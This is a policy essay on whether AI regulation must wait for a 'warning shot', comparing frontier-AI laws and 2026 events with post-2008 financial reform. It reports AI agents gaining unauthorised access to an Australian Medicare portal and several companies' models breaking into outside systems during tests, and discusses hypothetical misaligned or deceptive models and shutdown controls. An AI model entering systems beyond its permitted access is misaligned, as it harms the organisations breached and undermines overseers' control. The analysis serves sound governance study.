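The European Union, California and New York passed laws on the most advanced AI models without waiting for a disaster. The two American laws mainly require companies to publish and report information, and both replaced stricter bills that the states' governors had refused to accept as written. In 2026 AI systems broke into real organisations' computers, and governments responded with promises and executive action. By early December neither the US Congress nor the Australian parliament had passed a law on frontier models in response.

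### Three laws from quiet years

All three laws have special rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Whether a company counts as one depends partly on how many arithmetic operations it uses to train a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 |
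| Threshold for the main duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep models secure | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, disclose owners |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
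| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue could owe up to $300 million in fines under the European rules but only $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The Commission wanted one set of safety rules for the whole European market, and no single accident prompted the proposal. Supporters also pointed to existing harms such as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials who relied partly on an algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for tasks such as screening job applicants, but had no special rules for general-purpose models.

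California's legislature passed a strict bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut their models down, and it would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom then sought advice from a group of academics, who recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had endorsed. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes SB 53 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. No frontier model had caused a disaster between the veto and the signing.

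New York followed a similar path. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers agreed to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments copied much of California's law. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

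The law firm Fisher Phillips calls the final version of New York's RAISE Act "narrower and less punitive," but the amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad power to write and enforce rules for AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) that Hochul signed the act only days after President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

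The milder versions passed and the stricter ones failed, which is close to what Wall and Coffee would expect in calm times. The EU is a partial exception because its duties for frontier developers go further and carry real fines. Most of the companies under those duties are American, which probably made the duties easier for European legislators to accept.

AI did hurt people in these years, and legislators passed laws about those particular harms. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, after teenage victims had campaigned for the law. That October, California regulated companion chatbots after the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Having identifiable victims clearly helped these laws pass, but neither law deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

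### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months. The Option Space, a newsletter, treats the release as an early warning shot that opened a policy window. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risk, the EU amended its draft AI Act, and several countries set up institutes to test AI models. But the November 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced only a non-binding declaration.

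ChatGPT's release fits Birkland's definition loosely at best. It was sudden, and most officials learned of it along with everyone else. But while some people saw ChatGPT as a sign of danger, many others saw a useful product, and nobody could say who in particular was at risk. Even so, the release drew the kind of attention that usually requires an accident. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023.

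In Europe, ChatGPT affected the content of the AI law more than its timing. The EU's member states had already spent months on a section about general-purpose AI, which was in the draft they approved on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. They had left the details for later. ChatGPT made those details urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

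Even with this attention, France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace the binding duties with a voluntary code, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral. The final text kept binding duties but reserved the heavier ones for the most powerful models. In November 2025, after complaints from companies and the US government, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on uses such as hiring, which were due to apply in August 2026, until as late as December 2027, but left the duties of frontier developers on schedule.

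In the United States, President Biden responded with an executive order in October 2023. One provision required developers to tell the government about safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters, but the California and New York laws use the same threshold.

### The events of 2026

Each development below drew wide attention. The table shows what followed each one, but does not prove that the development caused it.

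| Event | Fit with Birkland's definition | Promises and bills | Executive action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic announces its Mythos model, April | Partial: showed a danger but did no harm | None of note | US executive order in June |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal, disclosed in September | Good, apart from the delay | A regulator, reporting duties and penalties | A government review |
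| Companies disclose break-ins during tests, from July | Weak singly, better as a cluster | US bills, without a vote in the full House by mid-September | A White House task force and a deadline for outside audits |
| Employees' letter in July, Amodei's proposals in November | None: people planned them | A US bill with similar ideas | None known |
| US midterm elections, November | None: a scheduled event | Three stronger bills | None |

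### Washington acts without Congress

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from general release, saying it was too dangerous. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the executive order of 2 June to this announcement. Like ChatGPT's release, the announcement demonstrated a capability, but this time the company itself stressed the danger.

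The order asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. It also tells officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities that will determine which models qualify. PPC Land observed that the structure closely resembled the Biden requirements Trump had revoked, except that it was voluntary. The administration therefore did not have to design a response from scratch.

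Concern about American competitiveness shaped the terms of Trump's executive order on AI. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that he was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but called off the signing because the order might hold back American companies. Officials had considered a 90-day review but cut it to 30 days, according to Mondaq. The final text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing," as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the White House denied overseeing AI models, saying that oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

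Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

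This was a much stronger step than anything in the California or New York laws, and it needed no vote in Congress. The officials in charge in June 2026 were willing to use the powers they had, whereas the Fed had been unwilling to use its mortgage powers before the 2007–09 crisis. But their action has no more legal protection than Biden's order had. Its cause is also hard to identify, because the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

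### The Medicare breach

Australia is the clearest case of an incident changing a government's plans. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

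The government was already planning an AI law. On 15 July, two months before the disclosure, it promised national AI standards that it expected to pass early in 2027. *AI in Australia's interests*, the announcement by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, dealt mainly with who would pay for data centres' electricity, how much water they could use and where companies could build them. The government also promised to protect artists' work, but the announcement had little on safety and no specific duties for the makers of frontier models.

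The plans changed within weeks of the disclosure. By 25 September the government was considering mandatory reporting of security breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reports that the consultation that opened in early October covered frontier model safety as well as data centres. On 10 November Albanese announced a new safety regulator. Frontier developers would have to improve their security, assess risks, publish safety frameworks, accept independent tests of their models and report incidents quickly. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, presents the package as the government's response to the breach.

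So the breach strongly influenced the content of a law that was already on the way, but it does not seem to have made the law come sooner. Most of the new duties had precedents in Europe or California, which may be why ministers could announce them within two months. The duties are not yet law, and on the day of the announcement the government had not set a date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

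*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), also found that the breach was less important for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness. It called the incident a "galvanising opportunity" and expected more like it. Its recommendations were more cautious than the ministers' announcement. For example, it advised the government to "consider" mandatory safety reports, which the ministers promised. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations, including one to consider changes to the criminal law. One possible change is an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

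The breach fits Birkland's definition better than any other AI event here. It was sudden and unusual, it had an identifiable victim, and it suggested that worse harm was possible. It fits less well on timing, because neither ministers nor the public knew about it for about three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and texts to show further delays inside the government. People notice a financial collapse because they lose money and firms close. An AI incident like this may not become a focusing event unless the company or the victim reports it, so it makes sense that mandatory reporting was one of the first measures ministers considered.

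It probably also helped that the agent had entered a government system, because ministers did not need anyone to lobby them about it.

### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly but found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported that Google had too.

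None of these incidents was much of a focusing event on its own, because the damage was limited and the public usually heard about it later, from the company responsible. Together they had more effect, for the reason Kingdon gave when he studied air accidents. After several competing companies had reported the same kind of problem within a few months, it was hard to blame one careless developer. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) links growing unease around the world to this series of incidents.

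Other warnings came in the same weeks without any new harm. In late August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers that frontier AI could undermine confidence across the financial system by changing the speed and scale of cyber attacks. Randall (2026) reports in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* that the board wanted authorities to agree on procedures for releasing frontier models safely, though it can only recommend them. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and warned that self-improving AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Even the sceptical Stauffer (2026) conceded in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* that the resignation dominated an afternoon's news.

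Eleven AI bills passed committee in Congress over the summer, including one that would require frontier developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes this to a lack of consensus and to Trump's opposition to regulation. The derivatives bills of 1994 stalled in much the same way.

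The White House again acted first. In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Three weeks before the announcement, he had called fears about AI a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). The break-ins and the approaching election may both have contributed to the change.

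### Companies and their employees ask for rules

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and he later set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block dangerous training, and companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

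In Kingdon's terms, the signatories and Amodei are policy entrepreneurs who had a proposal ready while the incidents were in the news. In early December, members of Congress published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which shares several features with that proposal. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast models' capabilities grow. The bill's sponsors may not have taken these ideas from Amodei, since safety researchers had discussed similar ones for years.

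Amodei's plan is at least evidence that the AI industry was divided, as the banks were over the consumer bureau. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Some firms did support financial laws passed in years without a crisis because the rules would hurt their competitors, but Amodei's plan would also slow Anthropic itself.

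### Public opinion and the midterms

Americans had wanted AI regulation for some time. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But in Pew's surveys, the share of Americans concerned about AI reached about half in 2023 and stayed there for the next two years, while Congress passed no law on frontier models. Public opinion alone therefore cannot explain why Congress became more active in 2026. The issue had also become more salient, so legislators stood to lose more by ignoring it.

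In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a major issue in campaigns all over the country, but according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If that is right, the election, like the Democratic victory of 2006, was mostly about other issues, but it could still change which AI bills get a vote.

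The clearest sign of a shift is in how bills in Congress treat state laws. In June Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By the first week of December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, including a new one from Trahan, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

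The bills differ in how strict they are. Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would also set mandatory safety standards and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

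The bills followed both the incidents and the election, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from each. The incidents probably explain why the bills focus on outside tests and control over dangerous models. The election probably explains why their sponsors no longer offered the industry relief from state laws in return. June's executive actions may also have made stricter bills seem less radical, because the government had already blocked two models.

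None of the three is close to becoming law. Any bill the new Congress passes in 2027 would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, those measures would not apply until the autumn of 2028.

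## Whether AI governance should wait for a warning shot

Few people who write about AI governance want governments simply to wait for a disaster. The disagreement is about how much governments can do beforehand. Some think binding rules will have to wait for a crisis, so governments should get ready for one. Others want rules now, often modelled on the ones banks got after 2008. Three policies are easy to confuse:

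| Policy | What governments do now | What they do after a warning shot | Example from finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a crisis | Leave companies' duties as they are | Write rules from scratch | Derivatives before 2008 |
| Preparing for a crisis | Draft laws, hire experts, decide which events should trigger action | Adopt the drafts | The commission of 1908 that studied central banks |
| Legislating before a crisis | Impose binding duties | Correct or tighten them | The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 |

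In a milder form of the first policy, governments wait for strong evidence of danger rather than for harm. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took roughly that position before he proposed legislation in November 2026.

### The case for preparing

In a March 2026 paper published by the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues make a detailed case for preparing for a crisis. They consider binding international rules close to impossible at present. The United States and China each want to lead, and governments know much less about the technology than the companies do. Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million for two years, which they say is less than major developers spend in a week. After a crisis, governments could have more to lose by doing nothing than by cooperating.

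They do not want a crisis, and they do not expect one to produce good rules by itself. In their view, the result depends on four factors:

- **Framing:** whether people see the event as a shared danger or as one company's mistake.
- **Authority:** whether somebody can act quickly, and whether others accept their right to do so.
- **Pathways:** whether institutions and legal procedures already exist for turning decisions into action.
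- **Incentives:** whether enough governments and companies have reason to keep the new rules.

Governments can work on all four in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues want them to draft treaties in separate parts, so negotiators can pick the ones that fit the crisis. Governments should also agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross, give their AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and define the conditions that would trigger emergency powers. One precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft existed for years before enough countries were ready to sign.

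*Did the Post-2008 Financial Reforms Need a Crisis?* attributes the reforms to four conditions that held at the same time. Every major economy suffered, experts understood the cause, the necessary institutions already existed, and emergency powers let officials act fast. COVID-19 was just as urgent, but governments argued about its origin and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

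The condition about institutions fits the financial case best, since the Basel Committee could start on new rules within weeks. The other conditions fit less well. Canada and Australia adopted Basel III without a banking collapse of their own. The cause of the crisis was also less clear than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest. When the official US commission on the crisis reported in January 2011, its ten members had split into three camps. Congress had already passed Dodd-Frank, so it evidently did not need an agreed explanation.

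Emergency powers explain the 2008 rescue better than they explain the reform that followed. The Fed could use them to lend to AIG overnight, but Dodd-Frank needed 60 votes in the Senate. Similarly, a government might use emergency powers to stop a dangerous AI model without ever passing a lasting law.

Case studies of crises also cannot show that international rules require a crisis. Governments agreed on the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without a disaster in either place. But those treaties mostly limited activities that few countries had started, and no large industry stood to lose from them.

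### What past disasters had in common

Disasters seem more likely to lead to international agreements when five conditions are already in place:

- an established body has the expertise and standing to bring governments together;
- the cause is clear;
- the harm crosses borders;
- the main governments have compatible interests;
- a workable solution is available.

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to no treaty, because the harm stayed within the United States and American regulators could fix the problems themselves. The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which produced two binding conventions within five months, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping countries affected by one. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan had the same severity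 rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and after Chernobyl the world's operators copied it. A small shock can therefore be useful later. The failure of Herstatt, for example, led to the Basel Committee.

The effort to protect the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for acting on a warning. Chemists proposed in 1974 that gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy ozone, and the industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol without needing a visible disaster. But by then the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, and a United Nations body had laid the legal groundwork.

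The 2008 collapse met most of the five conditions. AI currently meets fewer of them, because no international body has comparable authority over it and the two leading countries are rivals. But the conditions come from a handful of famous cases, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

### Whether people would recognise a warning

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a mistake to hope for warning shots. They find it callous to wish for a disaster, and they doubt that one would help much, because people would still need someone to explain what it meant.

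Suppose an AI system that controls hospital equipment kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Only people who already understood why an AI system might do this would treat it as a warning. Campaigners who make this argument therefore want to persuade people now, which they would have to do anyway.

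Another objection is that the idea is circular. If a warning shot is an event that convinces people of a danger, nobody can identify one until people have been convinced. A warning shot also falls short of catastrophe by definition, so an AI system's failed attempt to deceive someone may just look clumsy or funny. Its developer fixes the fault, and sceptics cite the episode as proof that such faults are harmless.

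Others reply that public attention comes in bursts, so it makes sense to have plans ready. Some also think accidents matter more to engineers than to politicians. For example, politicians already want flying to be safe, but investigators make it safer by studying crashes in detail.

The history of finance supports the critics on small shocks, since opponents of regulation could treat the rescue of LTCM as reassurance. But the 2008 collapse shook even Alan Greenspan's trust in lenders to protect themselves, so it is a counterexample to the stronger claim that events persuade only people who are ready for them. A large enough shock can change unprepared minds, but in AI a shock that large might do far more damage than a warning shot.

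### Copying the bank rules

Governments trying to regulate large technology companies face the same difficulties financial regulators faced before 2008, according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) about a working paper for the OECD. Some people therefore want to adapt the post-2008 rules before AI has its own crisis.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, offers one of the most detailed plans. Most AI safety policies judge one model or one company at a time, much as bank supervisors did before 2008. Nobody is responsible for dangers that build up across companies, for example because their systems depend on the same cloud provider or are vulnerable to the same trick. Mehta's plan would cover the systems that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and which few laws reach. It adapts six features of bank regulation:

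| Bank regulation | Mehta's equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing and stronger controls for riskier models |
| Surcharge for the most important banks | Strictest rules for "systemically important AI institutions" |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Stricter controls when capabilities advance quickly |
| Public disclosure | Published test results, incidents and computing use |
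| Living wills | Plans for shutting down a dangerous model |
| Experts at central banks | Government experts who can check companies' claims |

To decide how much protection a model needs, Mehta starts with a score for how much damage it could do:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is a number from 0 to 1 for how independently the model can act, and R is a number from 0 to 1 for how many users and other systems it can affect. A model with C = 10^27, A = 0.8 and R = 0.5 scores 4 × 10^26. If its developer seals it off so that R is 0.01, the score falls to 8 × 10^24. But the developer could quickly reconnect it to other systems, so Mehta sets a minimum R for very capable models.

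A second score counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to testers with better access. For example, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing count as 1,000 if the testers can examine the model's internal workings, but as 200 if they can only send it questions. A third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model that does badly on these scores would need more safeguards, such as outside audits, a slower release, or less access to networks and tools.

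Nobody has tested these scores yet, and Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders. Bank capital ratios had decades of accounting practice behind them and still misled investors about Lehman. The final Basel rules limit how much banks can gain from favourable models by requiring risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. Mehta wants similar protection for AI, with standard scoring tables and outside audits, but acknowledges that the plan might import only "the appearance of rigour." Its requirements for incident reports and shutdown plans look easier to carry out because they do not depend on getting a formula right.

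### Letting the industry regulate itself

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports favourable comments from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and even David Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar proposal, according to Lawfare. It would replace the improvised controls the government placed on Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

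Industry self-regulation under government supervision appeals to companies that would accept costly precautions if their competitors had to take them too. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, traces the model to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Some senators wanted President Roosevelt to nationalise the banks, but he chose to have industry bodies supervise their own members and the government supervise those bodies. Gruver, a retired partner at Goldman Sachs, thinks the companies know their business better than civil servants do.

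*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace…* (Steele, 2026) also draws on financial history but reaches a different conclusion. *The Art of Evading Regulation* (Roosevelt Institute, 2026) quotes Steele's view that self-regulation can be only "a small part" of the system. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that gaps in self-regulation led Congress to expand the SEC's powers in 1975.

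The record before 2008 supports Steele more than Gruver. When the securities firms that dealt most in derivatives agreed to voluntary standards in 1995, Congress felt less need to pass a law. FINRA's members in 2008 included the brokerage arms of Lehman and Bear Stearns, but much of the danger came from the parent companies' borrowing and derivatives, which FINRA did not supervise. The 1934 act followed the worst crash in American history, so it does not show that Congress would set up such a system in calm times.

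In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare current AI policy to software that programmers keep patching because nobody has time to rebuild it. Each time officials stretch a law written for another purpose, the next problem gets harder to fix. AIG's supervision before 2008 by an agency meant for savings and loans shows what can go wrong.

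### Harm that nobody can undo

All these proposals use finance as a guide, but an AI crisis could differ from a financial one in several ways. The most serious is that the damage might be permanent. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2007–09 crisis, but governments survived it and could change the rules afterwards. They might not be able to do that after the first large AI disaster.

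Waiting works only if a warning shot comes before a catastrophe, people recognise it, and governments then act in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance the warning shot comes first, a 60% chance people recognise it if it does, and a 50% chance governments act in time if people recognise it. The chance that waiting works is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24%. Waiting can therefore be unlikely to work even when each step is at least as likely as not.

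The usual reply is that warning shots are now quite probable. Companies replace their models often, so a misaligned model might act before it is ready rather than lose its chance. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so such an attempt could fail in an obvious way. The break-ins of 2026 make the first step more likely but add little support for the other two.

A premature law could also do lasting damage because, as Romano rightly argues, Congress seldom repeals financial statutes. But Congress loosened parts of Dodd-Frank within eight years, while no one could undo a catastrophe that destroys a society.

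### Containing the damage

In a panic, a central bank can lend to firms that cannot borrow elsewhere, as the Fed did in 2008. Mehta points out that AI has no equivalent. If a dangerous system spreads, no institution can provide the means to stop it.

Wilkinson and colleagues would try to build a partial substitute, including shutdown procedures and ways to send out software fixes quickly. Their example of the WannaCry computer virus shows the need for it. In May 2017 the virus infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. It stopped spreading when an independent researcher registered an internet address that appeared in its code, but governments cannot count on such a simple solution.

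Regulators can order a developer to withdraw a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but that would not work for a model that people have already downloaded.

Containing a financial crisis can weaken the case for reform, as it probably did with Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. AI has no equivalent of a central bank to limit the damage, so an AI incident might have more political effect than a financial one that started at a similar size, but only because it would do more damage.

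### Knowing the cause

Lehman's bankruptcy was public from the first day, and investors had been showing doubts about the firm for months. By contrast, Mehta notes that nobody continuously reprices an AI developer's risk the way lenders and investors reprice a bank's. Outsiders may not learn of an incident at all, as the delay over the Australian Medicare breach showed.

Governments can partly fix this by requiring companies to report incidents and by setting up independent investigators like those for air crashes. Reporting rules are also among the easier measures to pass, since California and New York adopted them without a disaster. Reports and investigations cannot settle every dispute about causes, but the split in the American commission suggests that this may not matter much, because legislators mainly need to know which companies and systems were involved.

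### Time to legislate

Dodd-Frank became law 22 months after Lehman failed, and American regulators adopted the main capital rules three years later, in July 2013. Mehta expects AI capabilities to change over weeks or a few quarters, while credit booms take years. If companies released a new generation of models every six months and governments responded to an AI crisis at the same pace as they did after Lehman, companies would release three more generations before the law passed and nine before regulators adopted the main rules.

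Governments can sometimes move much faster. Congress passed the bank bailout 18 days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and the Chernobyl conventions took five months. But the bailout was an emergency measure, and the conventions imposed fairly narrow duties. Drafts prepared in advance could shorten the process, though they would not settle the political fight over who bears the costs.

Mehta proposes saving time with rules that tighten when AI advances quickly. Regulators would consider stricter controls when an index showed rapid progress, and certain dangerous test results could trigger stricter controls immediately. Finance has tried both approaches, with mixed results. Basel III's buffer for credit booms relies on a similar index, but regulators decide whether to activate the buffer, and the Fed has so far kept its version at zero.

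Automatic triggers can also respond too late. A 1991 law requires regulators to take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls, and normally to close the bank soon after its capital drops below 2% of its assets. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, still met the top capital standard when regulators closed it in September 2008. Depositors had been withdrawing money faster than the bank's accounts recorded its losses.

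### Firms that become too important to regulate

If governments wait, AI companies may become so important that officials are afraid to restrain them. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, wrote that five large technology companies were expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, worries that many banks will depend on the same few models and react to a shock in the same way. It wants Congress to settle who is legally responsible for harm before those models become entrenched. Scherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, thinks companies may ask for public money if their investments fail, and gives arguments for refusing.

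The financial case offers some reassurance that large companies can still be regulated. The biggest banks had become so unpopular by 2010 that Congress gave them the strictest rules, though it refused to cap their size. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are a more worrying precedent. Congress left them alone in 2010 partly for fear of harming the housing market, which depended on them, and that dependence protected them better than popularity or lobbying alone could have.

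AI companies could gain the same protection if hospitals, banks and government offices came to rely on their models. An early rule requiring such users to keep a working alternative would make a model easier to switch off later. Developers would probably also resist it less than a licensing law, although users would have to pay for the alternative.

### The wrong rules

A crisis may also produce rules for the wrong problem. Ramzanali's plan concerns a crash in AI investment, which *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026) presents as a major opportunity for reform. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress Should Start Planning for a Potential AI Crash* says the proposed measures include requiring companies to disclose the true sources of large loans and allowing the government to buy abandoned data centres and run them for the public. These may be sensible responses to a crash, but they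 would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. If Congress passed them as AI reform, it might not return to the subject for years.

Having analysts prepare better proposals before a crisis, as Wall recommends, helps only if the proposals fit the crisis that comes. Romano's complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley was that Congress used a proposal that was ready but unsuitable. That risk is a good reason to prefer drafts in separate parts, as Wilkinson and colleagues do.

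Others worry that Congress will do too little. Dougherty (2026), in *Fighting Wall Street's Monopolies*, argues that Dodd-Frank failed to change the structure of the financial industry and that reformers should have bolder plans ready for the next collapse. Laws passed in calm times can also be bad, as the derivatives law of 2000 was.

### Preparation that needs a law

Some preparation requires legislation. Governments can draft a treaty or run an exercise without new powers, but they usually need a law to make companies report incidents or let inspectors test a model. The Fed could rescue AIG in 2008 because Congress had given it emergency lending powers in 1932. Regulators could take control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that September partly because of a law passed in July, but they had no comparable procedure for Lehman.

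*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends concentrating on this kind of preparation. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. This would cost companies less than Mehta's plan and leave governments better informed than waiting would. The risk is that officials will have the capacity but not use it, as happened with the Fed's power over mortgage lending. A law that builds capacity could reduce that risk by specifying in advance which test results or incidents oblige officials to act, or at least to explain publicly why they have not.
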